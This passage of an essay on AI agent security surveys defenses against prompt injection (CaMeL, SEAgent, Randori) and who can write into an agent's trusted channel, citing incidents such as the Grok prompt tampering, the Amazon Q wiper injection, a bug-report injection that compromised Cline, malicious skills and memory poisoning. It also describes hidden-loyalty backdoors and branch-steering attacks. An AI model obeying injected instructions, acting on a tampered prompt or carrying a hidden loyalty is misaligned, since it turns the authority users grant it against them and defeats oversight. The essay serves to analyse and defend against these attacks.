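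They start from the principle that an agent should do no more than a request requires. If T is the smallest set of actions that would fulfill the request, then an action τ is a privilege escalation whenever

τ ∉ T

where ∉ means "is not in". The definition covers a stranger's email that triggers a payment, and also one agent that persuades another to unlock a door. Its weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that nobody usually knows T in advance.

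SEAgent therefore relies on an approximation. As the agent works, it builds a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases, with an arrow wherever information passes from one to another. Five labels, set beforehand, describe what kind of thing each tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is private. Each rule describes a path through the graph and what to do when that path appears.

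Once the agent has read unfiltered outside material, the main rule against indirect injection blocks any moderately or highly sensitive write or execute action for the rest of that round. Other rules cover sensitive personal data sent to the email tool, databases that strangers could have altered, and agents from unverified developers. A rule can also leave the decision to the user, who can refuse the action, allow it once or always allow it. If no rule matches, the action goes ahead.

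That default makes SEAgent resemble a signaling firewall. It needs no change to the model, but it stops only the dangers that someone anticipated and wrote rules for.

On AgentDojo, 39 percent of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, another set of injection tests, including a category in which 80 percent had succeeded without it. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, so their results don't show how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks the same rules would have blocked.

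On API-Bank, SEAgent was somewhat more accurate than the unprotected agent on some tasks and less accurate on others, and it blocked only two harmless tasks. Average accuracy dropped to 68 percent, against 73 percent for the unprotected agent, when the researchers switched on the component that carries information from one round of conversation to the next. On tasks with two tools, it fell from 74 to 50 percent. Average time per task rose from about two seconds to between three and six. In longer conversations among several agents, SEAgent used about a third less text than the unprotected system, but the researchers had labeled no tools and enforced no rules in that test.

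In both of the harmless tasks that SEAgent blocked, the agent read a Wikipedia article and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Labeling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent these false alarms, as Ji and colleagues note, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also give strangers a way past the main rule. In the tests, OpenAI's o1 model proposed labels like this one and people checked them, so the guarantee depends on those labels being correct.

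### When an agent has to act on what it reads

The most serious objection to all these designs is that people want agents because they can read something and act on it. Ji and colleagues give an example in which a homeowner asks an agent to let in her daughter, whose ID is in a recent message. They showed that an attacker could tamper with the message and be let in even though CaMeL followed the correct plan. A policy requiring an ID from a trusted source would have kept out both the attacker and the daughter. SEAgent's main rule would presumably have done the same. Both IDs arrive in a message, so software that checks only where a value came from cannot tell them apart.

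One response is to accept that the agent will be able to do less. In a 2025 paper quoted by Willison, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, including several of CaMeL's designers, describe designs that deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". They consider this a good trade for security. It probably is for an agent with a narrow job, such as answering questions about orders, but it suits a general assistant much less well.

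Another reply is that fewer tasks than people assume depend on what the agent reads. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) tested this where it seemed least likely to hold, with agents that look at a screen and click. Such an agent normally looks again after every click. In this test, the agent had to write its entire plan before seeing the screen, including what to do if a browser was already open or a cookie notice appeared. Its plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that the agent never needed.

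This worked better than one might expect. Given five attempts at each task, the protected agent completed at least once 62 (57 percent) of the 109 automatically graded benchmark tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. On the first attempt it completed only 31. Foerster and colleagues argue that performance depends mainly on the planning model, so it should improve as models do. The strongest models had smaller losses on AssetOpsBench, which supports this argument.

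Their agent was still vulnerable to an attack they call branch steering. If the plan includes closing any cookie notice, the agent may click an advertisement that looks like one. The attacker misleads the quarantined model about what is on the screen without adding a step to the plan. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's code and getting a second model's opinion, but found attacks that evaded each defense.

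Policies help little here, because a click could log the user in or delete a file, depending on where it lands. The same difficulty may explain why *INFUSE* (2026) found no clear reduction in successful attacks when it tested a simplified gate modeled on CaMeL with agents that type commands directly into a computer. *INFUSE* limits that conclusion to its own version of the gate, but a rule about sending email is easier to write than a rule about commands that can do almost anything.

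Garby and colleagues offer a more flexible answer, which they call endorsement. Their agent, Randori, can write into its plan that it will treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. It must do this before reading any outside material, and anyone who inspects the plan can see the exception. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75 percent of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on, although Randori enforces only some of those policies. When the researchers removed endorsement, the score with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75 to 62.5 percent.

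Only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both on a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and pay whatever it specifies. The attacker replaces the file with a different bill. CaMeL's designers say their system isn't meant to stop this kind of attack, and Garby and colleagues regard it as a limit of every defense based on provenance. That seems right, because the user has given the file's author authority over the payment, so the software is following the user's instruction when it pays the attacker.

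The separation can disappear even when every step is permitted. In a related task, CaMeL without policies was asked to follow a file's instructions precisely. Its privileged model sometimes wrote a plan that read each instruction in the file and called whichever tool it named. Although the privileged model had never read the file, the file's contents determined which tools were called, which in effect recreated in-band signaling.

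The remaining option is to ask the user whenever a policy would block an action. According to Willison, CaMeL's designers warn of user fatigue, in which people who see too many requests begin to approve all of them. They would then also approve requests caused by an attack.

### Errors in the software itself

A separate channel also depends on the software that keeps it separate. Garby and colleagues examined CaMeL's interpreter and found ways for information to lose its label. Suppose a plan changes a value only when a secret condition is false. An unchanged value then reveals that the condition is true, but the interpreter updates the label only when the value changes. They also found that CaMeL retries failed plans outside the part of the software that tracks labels. Each failure can reveal a little about a secret, and enough retries could reveal all of it.

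Randori's interpreter is built in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. It comes with a proof that secret data cannot affect public results in any program it runs, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof rules out a large class of programming errors, but it does not cover a tool that someone has labeled wrongly or a planning model that endorses too much.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another weakness, which arises when one agent passes data to another. One agent may read an applicant database, mark the contents as untrusted and put them in a request to a second agent that sends messages. The second agent treats the request as its user's instruction, so a command hidden in the database reaches its privileged model with full authority. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their tests worked this way, even though each agent followed CaMeL's rules.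 Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the data's labels attached. It reduced successful attacks to zero, and its task completion rate on AssetOpsBench was only about three percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's.

Policies can be wrong in subtler ways, because CaMeL checks each tool call separately. A security team might require that no agent disconnect a computer from the network without approval, or that every incident ticket eventually be closed. The second rule concerns the whole plan, so no single check can enforce it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, translate the plan into a simplified map of every path it could take, then use a program called a model checker to test the rules on all of them before any tool runs. The approval rule, for example, becomes

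Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host))

where ⇒ means "implies". If the plan breaks a rule, the checker produces an example of how, and the privileged model tries again. The simplification errs on the side of caution, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. CaMeLoT can also use a language model to turn a request written in English into such formulas, which adds another translation that somebody has to check.

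### What each design still trusts

Commercial developers are interested in these ideas. Archestra, which makes software for AI agents, has published a post about the two-model design, and one of CaMeL's designers now works for the company AI Sequrity. But the measurements above all come from benchmarks, where researchers choose the tasks and write the policies. A business would have to write its own policies and maintain them.

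| Design | What it guarantees if the software works | What it gives up | Who and what it still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-model design | Untrusted text never reaches the model that calls tools | Tasks whose steps depend on the content of that text | The user, including anything the user pastes in; the controller |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan, and policies limit where data goes | Tasks whose steps emerge only from reading; with policies on, many that use untrusted data in a sensitive action | The authors of the request, the system prompt and the policies; some of the tools; the interpreter |
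| CaMeL for computer use | Text on a screen cannot add an action to the plan | Tasks with screens the planner did not anticipate | The author of the request; the planning model; the second model's account of the screen |
| Multi-CaMeL | CaMeL's guarantee extends across a hierarchy of agents | Slightly more than CaMeL | The same parties as CaMeL, with every agent running the extension |
| SEAgent | An action that matches a blocking rule does not run | Sensitive actions after the agent has read unfiltered material | The authors of the rules and labels; the makers of the tools; the monitoring software |
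| Randori | Secrets cannot affect public results, except through whether a program finishes | Tasks that need an endorsement, if the harness forbids it | The developer who labels the tools; the planning model's endorsements |

Every design in the table relies on someone to decide what the agent may do, and CaMeL and SEAgent give that person unusual power. Whoever writes the policy can permit a payment to any address, and the interpreter will carry it out even where a well-trained model might hesitate. A tired SEAgent user can also set policy by accident, because choosing to always allow an action makes the software write a permanent exception that takes priority over its other rules.

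## Who can write into an AI agent's trusted channel?

An AI agent will act on the words of many people without checking who they are. These people write its security policy, the model's training rules, its system prompt, the software around it, the files in a coding project, the add-ons a user installs, or the notes the agent keeps between conversations. More people hold each position lower in the ranking, and one bad message there usually reaches fewer users.

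| Party | Level of authority | Roughly how many people hold it | Whom one bad message would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Root, above every message | The leaders and a small group of staff at each company | Everyone who uses the company's models |
| Provider's staff | System messages and, for some, the training itself | Probably dozens at a large company | Everyone who uses the product |
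| Operator | Developer | A few people at each of many thousands of businesses | That business's customers |
| Whoever ships the agent's software | None of its own, but the software assigns the labels | A few people per product, plus anyone who gets their credentials | Everyone who installs the update |
| Authors of project files that load automatically | User or higher, depending on the agent | Anyone who can edit the project | Everyone who opens it with an agent |
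| Authors of tool descriptions and skills | User or higher, depending on the agent | Many thousands, since almost anyone can publish | Everyone who installs the add-on |
| Whatever writes to the agent's memory | Whatever level the harness gives stored notes | Potentially anyone whose text the agent reads | Usually one user, but in many later conversations |

Companies rarely publish who can edit what, so the estimates of how many people hold each position are rough.

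### The top of the ranking

OpenAI's root rules outrank every message, but they do not bind OpenAI. The company writes them, trains its models on them, and can change both the ranking and every rule below them. The next edition could, for example, again give OpenAI's system messages the same authority as the root rules.

An AI model has a single company, its provider, ranked above everyone else, whereas in the telephone signaling network nobody could expel a bad carrier. This makes a bad rule easier to fix, because the provider can retrain its model without persuading hundreds of other companies. But if the provider adopts a bad rule, operators and users cannot override it with their own instructions, which rank lower, though they can complain, sue or stop using the model.

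When a company publishes its rules, people have grounds to complain if a model departs from them. But the published rules may not cover all of the company's models, since it could train one for its own internal work on a different set.

### Hidden loyalties

Insiders acting outside a provider's official decisions are also a danger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, warn that a few insiders, or one senior person, could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model would appear to serve the company and its customers, but would favor the insiders when it mattered. If companies used such models to help build their successors, the loyalty might pass to the new models.

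There is no publicly known case of insiders training a hidden loyalty into a model that people use, so for now this is a forecast about what they could do. It matters because a hidden loyalty would be much harder to find than a bad system prompt. An employee can read and delete a prompt, which is a page or so of text, but a trained loyalty would be spread across billions of parameters, and nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from them.

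The Forethought report recommends that companies audit models for secret loyalties, and examine the training data and code as well as the finished model. It says companies should also secure their training systems against their own staff, including senior staff, and tell outsiders what rules they train models to follow. It also recommends giving several independent parties access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has them to itself.

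Auditing can uncover a planted aim, at least one of a milder kind. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and failed. This is encouraging for a company that wants to check its own models, but discouraging for anyone outside it. A real conspirator would also try harder than the researchers did to hide the evidence, and might have a say in who conducts the audit.

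### The change to Grok's system prompt

Editing a system prompt is far easier than tampering with training, and the change takes effect immediately. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. That day, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025), Grok answered questions about a streaming service, video games and baseball with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk has often promoted and the South African government strongly denies. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true, Grok gave an answer about white farmers.

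xAI took nearly two days to explain. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which it said broke company policy. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that someone had got around the existing review process for prompt changes. The company promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and it began publishing Grok's prompts. It did not say who had made the change, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out.

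It was the second such episode in about three months. In February 2025, Grok had received instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said at the time that an employee had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it. That staff could skip the review process twice suggests it depended on employees choosing to follow it.

Grok's behavior in May was, in a narrow sense, the goal of instruction-hierarchy training. The system prompt outranked the user, so the model followed the system prompt. "It doesn’t even really matter what you were saying to Grok," Golbeck said. No outsider had to trick the model with injected text, and a model that followed the hierarchy more faithfully would have done no better. Among the public incidents, this is the clearest example of a false instruction arriving through the trusted channel.

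People noticed within hours because the change was clumsy. Golbeck suspected that whoever wrote it had made a mistake that caused the answer to come up far more often than intended. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa would have reached fewer people, but it might have lasted for months, because a slanted answer to a political question looks much like an ordinary chatbot error.

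### Operators

Operators rank below the provider, but there are far more of them. A business generally needs only an account and a way to pay to write instructions at the developer level. Its staff, and any agency it hires to build the product, can then write them too. A bad instruction affects only that business's customers, who normally cannot read it.

The best-documented incidents involve parties other than operators, but this may be more because misuse by operators is harder to detect than because operators are honest. Suppose a shop tells its AI assistant to recommend whichever laptop earns the shop the most. The shop is entitled to instruct its assistant, just as the Saudi carriers were entitled to ask where their customers were, and a human salesperson might make the same recommendation. Whether this is misuse depends on what the customer was led to expect, which a security scanner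 can't determine.

### Whoever ships the software

OpenAI's ranking has no level for the publisher of an agent's harness, yet the harness assigns each piece of text its label. Someone who can alter the harness can therefore write at any level except root, and can also run code that never appears in the model's input. In this respect, the publisher may have more power over a user's computer than the model's provider does.

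In July 2025, an attacker was able to write into the trusted channel of Amazon Q, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a credential with more access than it needed let the attacker add malicious code to the extension's public source code, and that AWS's own release process then included it in an official version. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), relaying a report by 404 Media, describes the addition as a "wiper" prompt injection, meaning one intended to destroy data. Someone who claimed responsibility told 404 Media that they first submitted a change on July 13. The altered version came out on July 17.

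AWS says the malicious code reached customers but failed to run because of a syntax error, so it changed nothing on their systems. The company revoked the credential, withdrew the altered version and released a clean one. It published its bulletin on July 23, six days after the altered version's release. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but the number who received the altered version must be smaller.

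AWS is the only source for the claim that nothing ran. It published a digital fingerprint of the bad version, so anyone who kept a copy can confirm it is the right one and inspect it. Even by AWS's account, its review failed to stop the malicious code from being released, and customers escaped harm because that code contained a mistake.

A similar attack on Cline, another coding agent, got further in early 2026. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), quoting the security blog grith.ai, reports that for eight hours anyone who installed or updated Cline also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the computer, without agreeing to it. The altered version had about 4,000 downloads, but the number of machines may be lower because one machine can download a package more than once.

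The attacker had obtained the credential for publishing Cline through a prompt injection, when an AI agent that sorted incoming bug reports obeyed an instruction in one of them. Prompt injection can therefore give a stranger with no authority access to a trusted channel. The resulting update reached thousands of people who had never seen the bug report.

Even without tampering, an agent's harness (the software around the model) can give text the wrong trust label. *When Context Gets Root* (August 2026) tested six coding agents and found that the harness in all six could present low-trust text under a higher-trust label.

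### Files that load with a project

When coding agents open a project, they look for certain files and load them as standing instructions, such as how to run the tests or which code style to use. Unlike ordinary project files, these files have authority, and how much depends on the agent. *When Context Gets Root* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI give them the same authority as a user's message, while Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode give them more authority than ordinary user messages but less than the agent's core system prompt.

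So the same sentence from the same contributor may count as information, as a user's request, or as an instruction that outranks the user's, depending on which file it is in and which agent reads it. Few users are likely to know which applies. Perhaps three colleagues can edit the file on a private project, but on a popular public project anyone can propose a change, and the protection is a volunteer who reads the proposal before accepting it.

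Some project files can run commands without going through the model. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (June 2026) disclosed a flaw in software that Amazon Q's plugins rely on. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. AWS treats this as a failure to enforce a trust boundary and lists versions before 1.65.0 as affected. Users did get a warning, but they had to make a single decision about the whole project, which might contain the work of hundreds of people, and anyone who wants to look at the code has little choice but to agree.

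### Skills

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads and follows when it needs to do a new task. According to *When Context Gets Root*, harnesses typically place a skill's summary at a higher privilege level than the user's messages and its full instructions at the same level as those messages. Installing a skill therefore lets its author instruct the agent with the user's authority. The scripts usually run with the user's access to the computer.

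Very many people write skills for AI agents. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, neither of which vetted what it listed. They did this in January 2026, only about three months after Anthropic introduced the format in Claude Code. The skills came from 11,246 code repositories, which gives a rough idea of how many authors there were.

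The worst known outbreak involved OpenClaw, the agent that the altered Cline update installed. OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer and can operate programs, files and network connections there. Its users share skills through a marketplace called ClawHub. On February 2, 2026, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported finding hundreds of malicious skills among just over 3,000. One account had published 314 of them, with harmless descriptions such as finance tracking and social media analysis. A separate audit, listed in the AI Incident Database's *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026), found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, about 12 percent.

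Liu and colleagues found a far lower rate. They first screened their 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, then ran the 4,287 that matched on isolated computers stocked with fake passwords. Two of the researchers examined every skill that misbehaved and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 percent of the total. The sources differ, since ClawHub was a young marketplace that attackers had just flooded, while the two registries mostly indexed existing public code. The method could also have missed some malicious skills, because each test run lasted at most a minute and a skill could wait longer than that before doing harm.

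A few publishers produced many of the malicious skills in both studies. One actor, who copied well-known brands, produced 54.1 percent of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyzed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and attributes most of them to a few large campaigns. Counting skills therefore exaggerates the number of attackers, but it shows how much one person can publish when nobody checks.

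The number of people these skills harmed is much less clear. Paubox, which sells email security, puts downloads of the most prolific publisher's skills at nearly 7,000. Researchers and automated scanners probably made some of those downloads. Paubox also describes a test in which the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly published a demonstration skill, and 16 developers in seven countries downloaded it within eight hours. OpenClaw later hired him as its lead security adviser.

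Most of the ClawHub skills were ordinary malware. They told the user to download and run a program during setup, and the program then stole passwords and cryptocurrency. No antivirus product flagged one skill that VirusTotal examined, because the package contained almost no code and the harm came entirely from its instructions to the user. *MalSkillBench* concludes that most of its sample is familiar software supply-chain abuse rather than a new kind of attack. Agents do make theft easier to disguise, because an agent that reads someone's passwords during a task may seem to be logging in, while an ordinary program that reads them looks suspicious.

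A smaller group of malicious skills used the trusted channel to command the agent. *MalSkillBench* describes skills that rewrote the agent's standing instructions, including those that define its identity and purpose. Liu and colleagues distinguish skills that steal data by running outside code from skills that take control of the agent through written instructions, and found that few skills do both. Attacks that take control of the agent are better evidence that risk has moved with the channel than password theft is, because they depend on the agent obeying what it has installed.

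Marketplaces removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported. OpenClaw also arranged for VirusTotal to scan everything on ClawHub at publication and every day after that. ClawHub blocks skills that the scan finds malicious but only puts a warning on those that look suspicious. OpenClaw called the scan "not a silver bullet" and acknowledged that harmful instructions in plain English won't trigger a virus signature. Part of the scan uses a language model to read those instructions, which helps, but the model can misjudge them.

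*MalSkills* (2026), a March study of about 150,000 skills in seven registries, suggests that such checks miss many malicious skills. Its detector flagged 620 skills, and manual review confirmed 400 of them as malicious, including 262 in three registries that claimed to have security checks. The study promotes its own detector, and the registries had not yet confirmed its findings. Still, reviewers read all 620 flagged skills. More than a third were false alarms, which suggests how hard screening is for a registry that receives thousands of new skills a week.

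### Tool servers

Agents often connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models tools. An MCP server gives the agent a list of tools, each with a description of what it does and when to use it. The server's owner writes the descriptions and runs the tools' code, so the owner influences both what the agent decides and what happens when it uses a tool.

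In September 2025 the email company Postmark warned of a fake tool server published under its name. An impostor had released 15 versions that earned users' trust, then made the 16th secretly copy their emails to an outside server. Postmark had never published a tool server through the channel the impostor used. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports that people were downloading the fake 1,500 times a week before a security company noticed the change.

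Here the user asked the agent to send an email, and the agent did so with a tool that worked as described except that it added one extra recipient. The agent did not follow any false instruction. Careful users who inspected an early version of the tool would have found nothing wrong, and their approval carried over to a later version they had not seen. Trusting software for its name or track record has this weakness wherever the software updates itself.

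The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes tool servers that pose as cryptocurrency exchange tools and launch password-stealing software on Windows before the agent makes its first tool call. CaMeL's policy checks would come too late to stop them.

A genuine tool server can also be the weak point. The German web hosting company Mittwald ran one that let customers manage their websites through AI assistants. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reports that an attacker exploited a flaw in it, went unnoticed for eight days and compromised 56 customer projects. According to the company's timeline, set out in *Mittwald* (Cornelißen, 2026), the attacker first tested the flaw on October 21, 2026, and spent several days behaving like a normal customer. On October 27 he opened another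 account and exploited the flaw within minutes. Mittwald noticed on November 4 and switched the server off.

The attacker had been reading session tokens, the temporary credentials that show a customer has already logged in, and could presumably use them to act as the customer. A second attack came during the night before November 12, and Mittwald again shut down its customer portal and remote access. Its managing director, Robert Meyer, believes the attacker used AI because only seconds separated some of the steps. As Martin observes, ordinary scripts are fast too, and the company offered no other evidence. It is also unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in open-source MCP software that other companies also use.

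### Memory

Many assistants keep notes about their users and bring them into later conversations. These notes are supposed to come from the user's own remarks, but the model often decides what to store, and it may store something that a stranger wrote. When the assistant uses that note later, the user may have no reason to connect it to the conversation that produced it.

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses were already trying to exploit this for marketing by hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a user clicked one, their assistant received a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools made the technique easy to copy.

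These counts cover attempts, not how many assistants stored the instruction or changed their advice because of it. The companies were advertising, which is less serious than stealing passwords, but the same method could be used to influence advice about medicines or investments. Each click affects one person, so a single message does little harm, and a user who gets a slightly biased recommendation three weeks later is unlikely to report it.

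### Matching the telephone routes

Attackers got into the telephone signaling network by buying access, leasing an address, breaking in or misusing a job inside a carrier. Break-ins and insider access have clear parallels among AI agents, but leasing has only a loose one. Before ClawHub began scanning, it let publishers it had not checked benefit from its standing as OpenClaw's marketplace, much as a carrier lets a lessee use its name, but the publishers did not need to rent anything. Operators do buy their access, though most have the same ordinary reasons as the businesses that send text messages for banks.

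The fake Postmark server fits none of the four routes, because its author used a name that belonged to someone else. Project files and memory have no match either, because a telephone switch did not follow instructions from a document that a customer had opened or from notes on the customer's earlier conversations. The provider's row is empty because the four routes are ways for somebody else to gain the access that the provider already has.

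| Party | Purchase | Lease | Break-in | Insider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | | | | |
| Provider's staff | | | | Grok, May 2025; hidden loyalties, a concern with no publicly known case |
| Operator | Paid developer accounts, mostly for legitimate use | | | |
| Whoever ships the agent's software | | | Amazon Q, July 2025; Cline, early 2026 | |
| Authors of project files | | | | |
| Authors of tool descriptions and skills | | ClawHub skills, February 2026 (loose match) | Mittwald's tool server, October 2026 | |
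| Whatever writes to the agent's memory | | | | |

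## What must companies and agents take on trust from one another?

Ana wants a hotel room in Lisbon for three nights. She tells a travel company's AI assistant that she will pay no more than €400 in total and must be able to cancel for free. The travel company is the operator, and a separate provider runs the model behind its assistant. The assistant looks for rooms through a booking service's tool server. The booking service buys rooms from a hotel group, which takes reservations through its own AI agent.

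Ana chose the travel company. She may never have heard of the other three businesses, and none of them can easily ask her what she wanted.

### One booking, step by step

| Who receives something | What arrives | What the receiver can verify | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel company | Ana's login and request | Someone has Ana's password or phone | That person is Ana |
| Provider's servers | The system prompt and Ana's message | The account key belongs to the travel company | Someone entitled to write the prompt wrote it |
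| Model | One sequence of text with role labels | Almost nothing | The harness put each piece of text under the right label |
| Booking service | A request from the assistant, with an access token | The token is genuine and covers bookings | The request matches what Ana asked for |
| Hotel group's agent | A message from the booking service | The message came from the booking service | A customer wants this room on these terms |
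| Assistant, on the way back | A confirmation | It came from the booking service | The hotel is holding the room on the stated terms |

The model makes the most important decisions in this chain but can verify the least. It never receives the account key or checks Ana's password. If text in the conversation is presented as coming from the provider, the model can judge it only by its role label and its plausibility. The software around the model has to do the checking, and it usually checks who is connected, which is easier to establish than what Ana meant.

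Ana also has to trust the travel company in a way that it doesn't have to trust her, because its instructions outrank hers under schemes such as OpenAI's and she normally can't read them.

### The confused deputy

An outsider can misuse a program's authority without breaking into the program. In the classic account, *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

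Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler kept statistics about its own use in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging notes. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, so the notes overwrote the billing records.

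Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which it was using. The compiler could have refused that one file name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some customers might have had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

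Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability identifies a file and carries permission to use it, so a program cannot name a file without also showing that it has a right to it. Under that system, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the customer did not have. CaMeL borrows the term but uses it for labels on data, not for permissions of this kind.

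The booking service could easily become a confused deputy. It has the right to cancel any reservation it has made with the hotel group. If a stranger with an ordinary account asks it to cancel Ana's reservation, and it checks only that the account is valid, it will pass the request on. The hotel group will then cancel the reservation because the booking service is entitled to make that request.

Ana's assistant is in a similar position. It can spend her money, and it reads hotel descriptions that strangers wrote. A stranger who puts a prompt injection in one of those descriptions is trying to use her authority. This is harder to fix than Hardy's case. The compiler kept its own file name and the customer's in separate places, so a programmer could have attached the right authority to each, but a language model doesn't keep Ana's instructions separate from the hotel descriptions in that way.

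### What the Model Context Protocol checks

Two standards cover most of the connections in Ana's booking: MCP, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects independent agents to each other. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation. Both are widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits.

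The current version of MCP dates from July 28, 2026. Its rules on access, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), are optional, so a tool server can follow the standard and check nobody. When a remote server does use them, a typical connection works like this:

1. The assistant's software contacts the booking service's tool server, which refuses the request and points to an authorization server, the system that issues access tokens.
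2. Ana's browser opens a page where she logs in and approves the connection.
3. The authorization server issues a token for use at that one tool server. The token covers certain scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files.
4. The assistant's software sends the token with every request, and the tool server checks that it is valid, covers the request and was meant for that server.

Without the last check, a leaked token meant for one service could be used at another. For the same reason, a tool server must not pass Ana's token on to anyone else. To contact the hotel group, the booking service needs a separate token issued by the hotel group's side.

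This is a sound rule that protects Ana from theft, but it also removes the most obvious link between her approval and the final purchase. The new token may represent Ana, if she has also approved access with the hotel group, or it may represent only the booking service, in which case the hotel group has no evidence that she is involved.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) applies Hardy's term to tool servers that act as go-betweens for an outside service. Such a server may present all its client programs to that service under a single identity, so an attacker's program could benefit from consent that Ana gave to a different one. The server must therefore ask for her consent separately for each newly registered program. The document also warns that requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to a server, and recommends tokens that expire quickly.

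Scopes are also much broader than most requests. A permission to make bookings covers both an €80 hostel and an €8,000 suite. If the assistant later needs a permission it lacks, its software is supposed to ask, under the standard, for the new one together with those it requested before. This keeps Ana from losing access halfway through a task, but it also means that an assistant's authority tends to grow as it works, even though Ana's request hasn't changed.

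### What Agent2Agent checks

A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and received a small update in May. Over 150 organizations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

An agent that uses A2A publishes an agent card, a file that describes what the agent does, where to reach it and how to log in. The hotel group can sign its card so that the booking service can detect any later change. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) urges developers to check these signatures because "an unverified card is a URL a stranger chose for you". An impostor could copy the hotel group's card and change only the address. The card's descriptions also go into the other agent's model, so a prompt injection hidden in them can reach that model.

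A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since it was signed. The booking service must still decide whether to deal with the company that signed the card, and even an honest company's card can describe a badly run agent.

According to a 2025 version of the A2A documentation, messages carry no user or client identity. The connection establishes who is calling. The hotel group's agent can therefore confirm that it is talking to the booking service, but the standard message has no place for proof that the booking service is acting for Ana.

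Agents must check that a caller is authorized for each operation, such as starting a task or looking up its progress, but each company decides what to authorize. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, points out that an A2A request has no field that names the action the caller wants. The hotel group's agent has to work that out from the text of the message, so ordinary software at the boundary has no definite action to check against a list of permitted ones.

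AGNTCY suggests that callers could declare the action in an added field. The receiving agent would have to treat the declaration as a limit the caller accepts, and still check what it is being asked to do. Otherwise a caller could gain permission for an action just by declaring it.

One useful safeguard in version 1.0 is that an agent that lacks permission for a step can pause its task and ask for authorization. Each agent above it can pause too, until the request reaches a person. If the hotel group's agent found only a nonrefundable room, the request could go back through the booking service and the assistant to Ana.

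The standard does not define what an approval from her would cover, how long it would last or how she could withdraw it, but it includes a warning that agents should not assume one approval covers later messages in the same task. Ghumare adds that credentials should be sent separately from the conversation, because every agent in the chain can read everything in it. Bell's engineers made a similar separation when they moved their control signals, though for other reasons.

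### How Ana's limits disappear

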